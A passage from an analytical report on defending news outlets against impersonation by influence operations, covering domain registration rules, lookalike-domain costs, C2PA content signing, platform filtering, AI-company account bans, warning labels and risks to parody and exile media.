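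Several countries don't have the rules yet. The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* reports that the European Commission has referred Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's top court. France's delay is a particular problem because roughly 100 of CopyCop's invented newspapers have .fr addresses.

Where the rules do apply, they vary by country. Moynihan (2024), in *Trends in the Transposition Journey of Art 28 of NIS2*, expected some governments to accept a simple email confirmation, and warned that companies could shop around for the most lenient country. SIDN, the Dutch registry, similarly argues in *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off* that buyers will tend to go wherever registration is cheap and easy, and adds that low prices matter most to customers with dubious motives.

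The same rules can hurt honest publishers. In March 2026 the German company IONOS ended its privacy option for every domain ending it sells and made business customers' details public, according to webhosting.today's *NIS2 is reshaping hosting whether you are ready or not* (2026). A public address is at most a nuisance for a shop, but it is a greater risk for a small exile magazine that has registered as a company and uses somebody's flat as its office.

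DENIC can also check domains that have caused no trouble for years, according to its *Domain holder verification*. If the owner doesn't respond, DENIC takes the domain offline, ends the contract after 83 days and later releases the name for anyone to register. Phishers send fake verification requests in DENIC's name, so a local paper might reasonably ignore the real emails and could then lose its address to an impersonator.

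### Buying the variants first

A newspaper can register likely lookalike domains so that nobody else can. The table shows what this would cost The Washington Post, assuming each domain costs $10 a year. The calculation uses the 1,591 domain endings that existed in July 2024, some of which are closed to ordinary buyers.

| What the newspaper buys | Domains | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact name under every ending | 1,591 | about $16,000 |
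| Every one-error misspelling under .com | 1,068 | about $10,700 |
| All of those names under every ending | about 1.7 million | about $17 million |
| Its name with an added word | unlimited | unlimited |

A large newspaper could afford either of the options in the first two rows, but it would have to pay for thousands of domain names every year, while an impersonator needs only one, which may cost $2.

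An outlet could more sensibly buy its name under a short list of domain endings, namely the cheapest ones and those earlier clones have used. Lim and colleagues found that phishers often put a brand's exact name under a different, cheap ending, and some of these endings cost as little as $1. Buying the list would stop others from registering the most convincing addresses, but it wouldn't do much to hinder a determined operator. If walla.ist had been taken, Doppelganger's buyers could have picked one of several hundred other endings.

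Monitoring scales better because one search covers every domain ending. An outlet that found a new lookalike in its first week could send the address to platforms and browser makers before the site had any readers. But the outlet couldn't yet point to any harm, so I expect many recipients would wait before acting.

Registrars could also block suspicious domain names when customers try to buy them. Nosyk and colleagues tried to add names such as facebook-login-page to a shopping basket and found two registrars that blocked them, though one still allowed them from an older account. A similar filter for newspapers would have to handle titles that are ordinary words, such as Libération.

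### Denials and lists of genuine addresses

A forged video has no domain to buy or block, so the outlet's main defence is to say quickly that it didn't make the video. The denial makes the impersonator less credible, at least to people who see it. It also gives search engines and chatbots a reliable source on a topic that no real outlet has covered, provided the page states the false claim and says plainly that the outlet never published it.

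Denials can also spread a story that hardly anyone had seen. The contractor behind Doppelganger counted fact-checks as a sign of success, which is a good reason not to publicize obscure fakes. An outlet could list those on a permanent page that it doesn't promote, and use its news channels only to deny forgeries that have reached a sizable audience.

Outlets can also publish a machine-readable list of their genuine web addresses and social media accounts. A platform could then check whether the address of any page bearing Le Point's masthead is on Le Point's list. The list has to be kept somewhere the impersonator can't copy and alter it, such as a register run by a third party. Such lists don't help against invented outlets, which can publish accurate lists of their own addresses.

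### Signing a video

C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets a publisher attach a signed record to a picture, video or sound file. The record is known as Content Credentials. For a broadcaster, the process runs as follows:

1. The broadcaster applies for a certificate, and IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, verifies its identity. IPTC (2024) launched a public list of the certificates that belong to verified publishers. The broadcaster also holds a private key, a secret number used for signing.
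2. Software calculates a hash of the finished video, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The software writes the hash into a manifest, a record that can also describe how somebody filmed and edited the video.
4. The broadcaster signs the manifest with its private key, and the manifest travels with the file.
5. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature against the certificate, and looks for the certificate on IPTC's list.

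If somebody changes a frame, the hashes no longer match. Somebody who makes a new video with Le Point's logo can't sign it as Le Point without stealing the outlet's key. Since 2026, only tools that have passed a conformance programme can produce signatures that count as trusted, according to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026). A signature doesn't show that the content is accurate, and IPTC's *Media Provenance* states that it confirms only who the publisher is.

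Forging a signature is very hard, but Matryoshka's operators can keep posting unsigned videos. The standard stops them only if viewers find a missing signature suspicious, and whether they should depends on how many genuine videos are signed.

Suppose a viewer thinks a video has probability p of being forged before checking for a signature, a share s of the outlet's genuine videos reach viewers with their signature intact, and all forgeries are unsigned. If the video is unsigned, the probability that it is forged becomes p/(p + (1 − p)(1 − s)). The table uses a p of 10 percent.

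| Genuine videos that arrive signed | Chance that an unsigned one is forged |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

Most outlets are probably near the top of that table or below it. The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the German broadcaster WDR were on IPTC's list when it launched, and IPTC has since added others, including Deutsche Welle, AFP and France Télévisions. IPTC mentions only two of the ten outlets whose names NewsGuard found most often on forged reports. These two, the BBC and Deutsche Welle, account for 58 of the 906 forgeries.

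Outlets on the list don't necessarily sign everything, either. In September 2025, the BBC was still testing a Sony video camera that signs footage as it records (Parnall and Halford, 2025, *Content Credentials*). BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* describes a trial in which the BBC signed its journalists' verification notes on pictures from devices that can't sign. CEETV reports that the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne has a test version on its website. Files can also lose their manifests when people copy or convert them, although a watermark can help software find the manifest again.

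Broadcasters have mostly tested whether the labels raise trust. In the most quoted result, 83 percent of people trusted the media more after seeing the BBC's credentials, based on 1,200 people who chose to take part and answered three multiple-choice questions. BBC R&D's *Does provenance build trust?* reports that the broader quantitative research found a mainly neutral effect, with some gain among people who don't use the BBC.

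*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a larger experiment. The researchers showed article previews to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Labels made the pictures seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. These results don't show that labels help people spot forgeries. Testing that would require showing viewers an unsigned fake attributed to an outlet that normally signs its content, and seeing whether they notice.

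Signing could expose a source or a reporter if the manifest records where and when somebody filmed. IPTC also says the entry requirements for its list may be restrictive while it introduces the list gradually. If platforms began to hide unsigned video, both forgers and the outlets left off the list would lose readers, and small or exiled newsrooms would probably be over-represented among those outlets.

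### Platforms, search engines and chatbots

Platforms control access to readers, which AI has hardly made cheaper. In the earlier cost example, AI saved an operator $19,950 on articles that reached 500,000 readers, or about four cents a reader. Raising the cost of reaching each reader by four cents would cancel that saving. Doppelganger paid up to $1.42 a click in 2022, and at that price four cents is an increase of about 3 percent.

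Identity checks on advertisers could make impersonation harder, because impersonators would need a new verified account each time a platform closed one. They could get around the checks by using front companies or buying accounts from real businesses. It's unclear how much the checks would add to their cost per click, and only the platforms have the figures.

Blocking links does little against operators who use disposable domains. A platform would do better to follow each link to its final page, from an ordinary network address in the target country, and block the destination. Cloaking services would try to recognise these visits, so the platform would have to keep changing its method.

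Search engines and chatbots can leave known fake sites out of their results. The operator then loses the readers who would have arrived after the original posts stopped circulating. Filters miss new sites until somebody lists them, and a rule that treats new domains as suspect would miss clones that operators had held in reserve. Filtering also fails when a genuine outlet has published the material, as happened with the Iranian articles that OpenAI uncovered in October 2026. If a filter removes the only pages about an invented scandal, the chatbot needs to say that it found no reliable report, or it may guess.

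### Account bans by AI companies

OpenAI's October report covers two operations and shows what a company can learn from its customers' prompts. In the Russian one, a front organisation called the Social Research Center posed as a Latin American think tank and employed local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators had used ChatGPT to write reports about wages, hiring and firing. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), OpenAI concluded from these reports that the operators probably controlled the centre. Such records would have been hard to get from outside.

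OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few had scored above 2. It gave the Russian operation a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. Official denials count towards the rating. During protests in Bolivia in May, for instance, the Russian group released a fake recording of a water company employee saying the government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The score therefore measures attention rather than how many Bolivians believed the clip.

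The bans came too late to undo any of this. The recording had circulated months before OpenAI published its report, and closing an account doesn't withdraw an article that an outlet has already printed. Operators also come back. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, has a chapter on a "recidivist" campaign, Storm-2035. That October, OpenAI linked people it had banned the year before to an operation that Anthropic had disrupted. John Mark Dougan went further and built his own server.

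Account bans by AI companies probably help more by exposing impersonation than by preventing it. Investigators elsewhere can search for the invented names, and editors can check their archives for them. But a company's access to users' plans also puts honest users at risk. It can read a dissident's plans as well as a propagandist's, and a reporter who writes under a pseudonym for safety may look a lot like a false persona.

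### Warnings and advance explanations

Experiments suggest that warning labels work reasonably well. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined data from 21 experiments involving 14,133 people. Labels on false headlines reduced belief in them by about 28 percent and willingness to share them by about 25 percent. The effects were smaller but still present among people with little trust in fact-checkers.

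A warning label can only go on an item that somebody has already checked. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) reported in *The Implied Truth Effect* that putting warnings on some false headlines makes people find the unlabelled false ones more believable. Matryoshka posts so many videos that many would always remain unlabelled.

Explaining manipulation techniques in advance doesn't require anyone to check each item. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos about techniques such as emotional language and false choices. People who watched them became better at recognising those techniques. When the researchers ran the videos as adverts on YouTube, the improvement was about 5 percent.

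A forged article in calm newspaper prose may use none of those techniques. An equivalent lesson would teach readers to check the source by looking at the ending of the web address and searching the outlet's own site for the story. This takes perhaps half a minute, which is longer than most people will give a post they are scrolling past. The lesson would also need careful wording, since the Süddeutsche Zeitung quiz lowered readers' trust in genuine news too.

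### Parody and critical media

Nearly every power described here would work just as well against a satirist or an opposition newspaper. Automatic enforcement is the most obvious danger. A registrar that suspended every site flagged by Hounsel and colleagues' classifier would take down about 19 other sites for each disinformation site. Registries make a milder version of this argument about identity checks. CENTR's *Member States guidance on NIS 2 Article 28 implementation around the corner* favours risk-based checks, so that most domain owners aren't burdened because of a few bad ones.

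The grounds for acting matter as much as the error rate. A rule against manipulative narratives would cover a good deal of lawful opinion, while a rule against using another outlet's name to deceive readers would cover washingtonpost.pm but not a harsh critic of the Post. Under the second rule, a parody could stay online with a clearer label, but the operator of a propaganda clone would gain nothing by adding one.

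Invented outlets are harder to deal with because a real outlet can be wrongly labelled as one. Writers for an exile paper may use false names to protect relatives at home, and a government could use this as grounds to declare the paper fake. It would help to let the paper prove its identity privately to an independent body, and to keep anyone the paper reports on out of the decision.

Mistakes also need to be corrected quickly. A newspaper wrongly blocked during an election campaign may not return until after the vote if its appeal takes three weeks.
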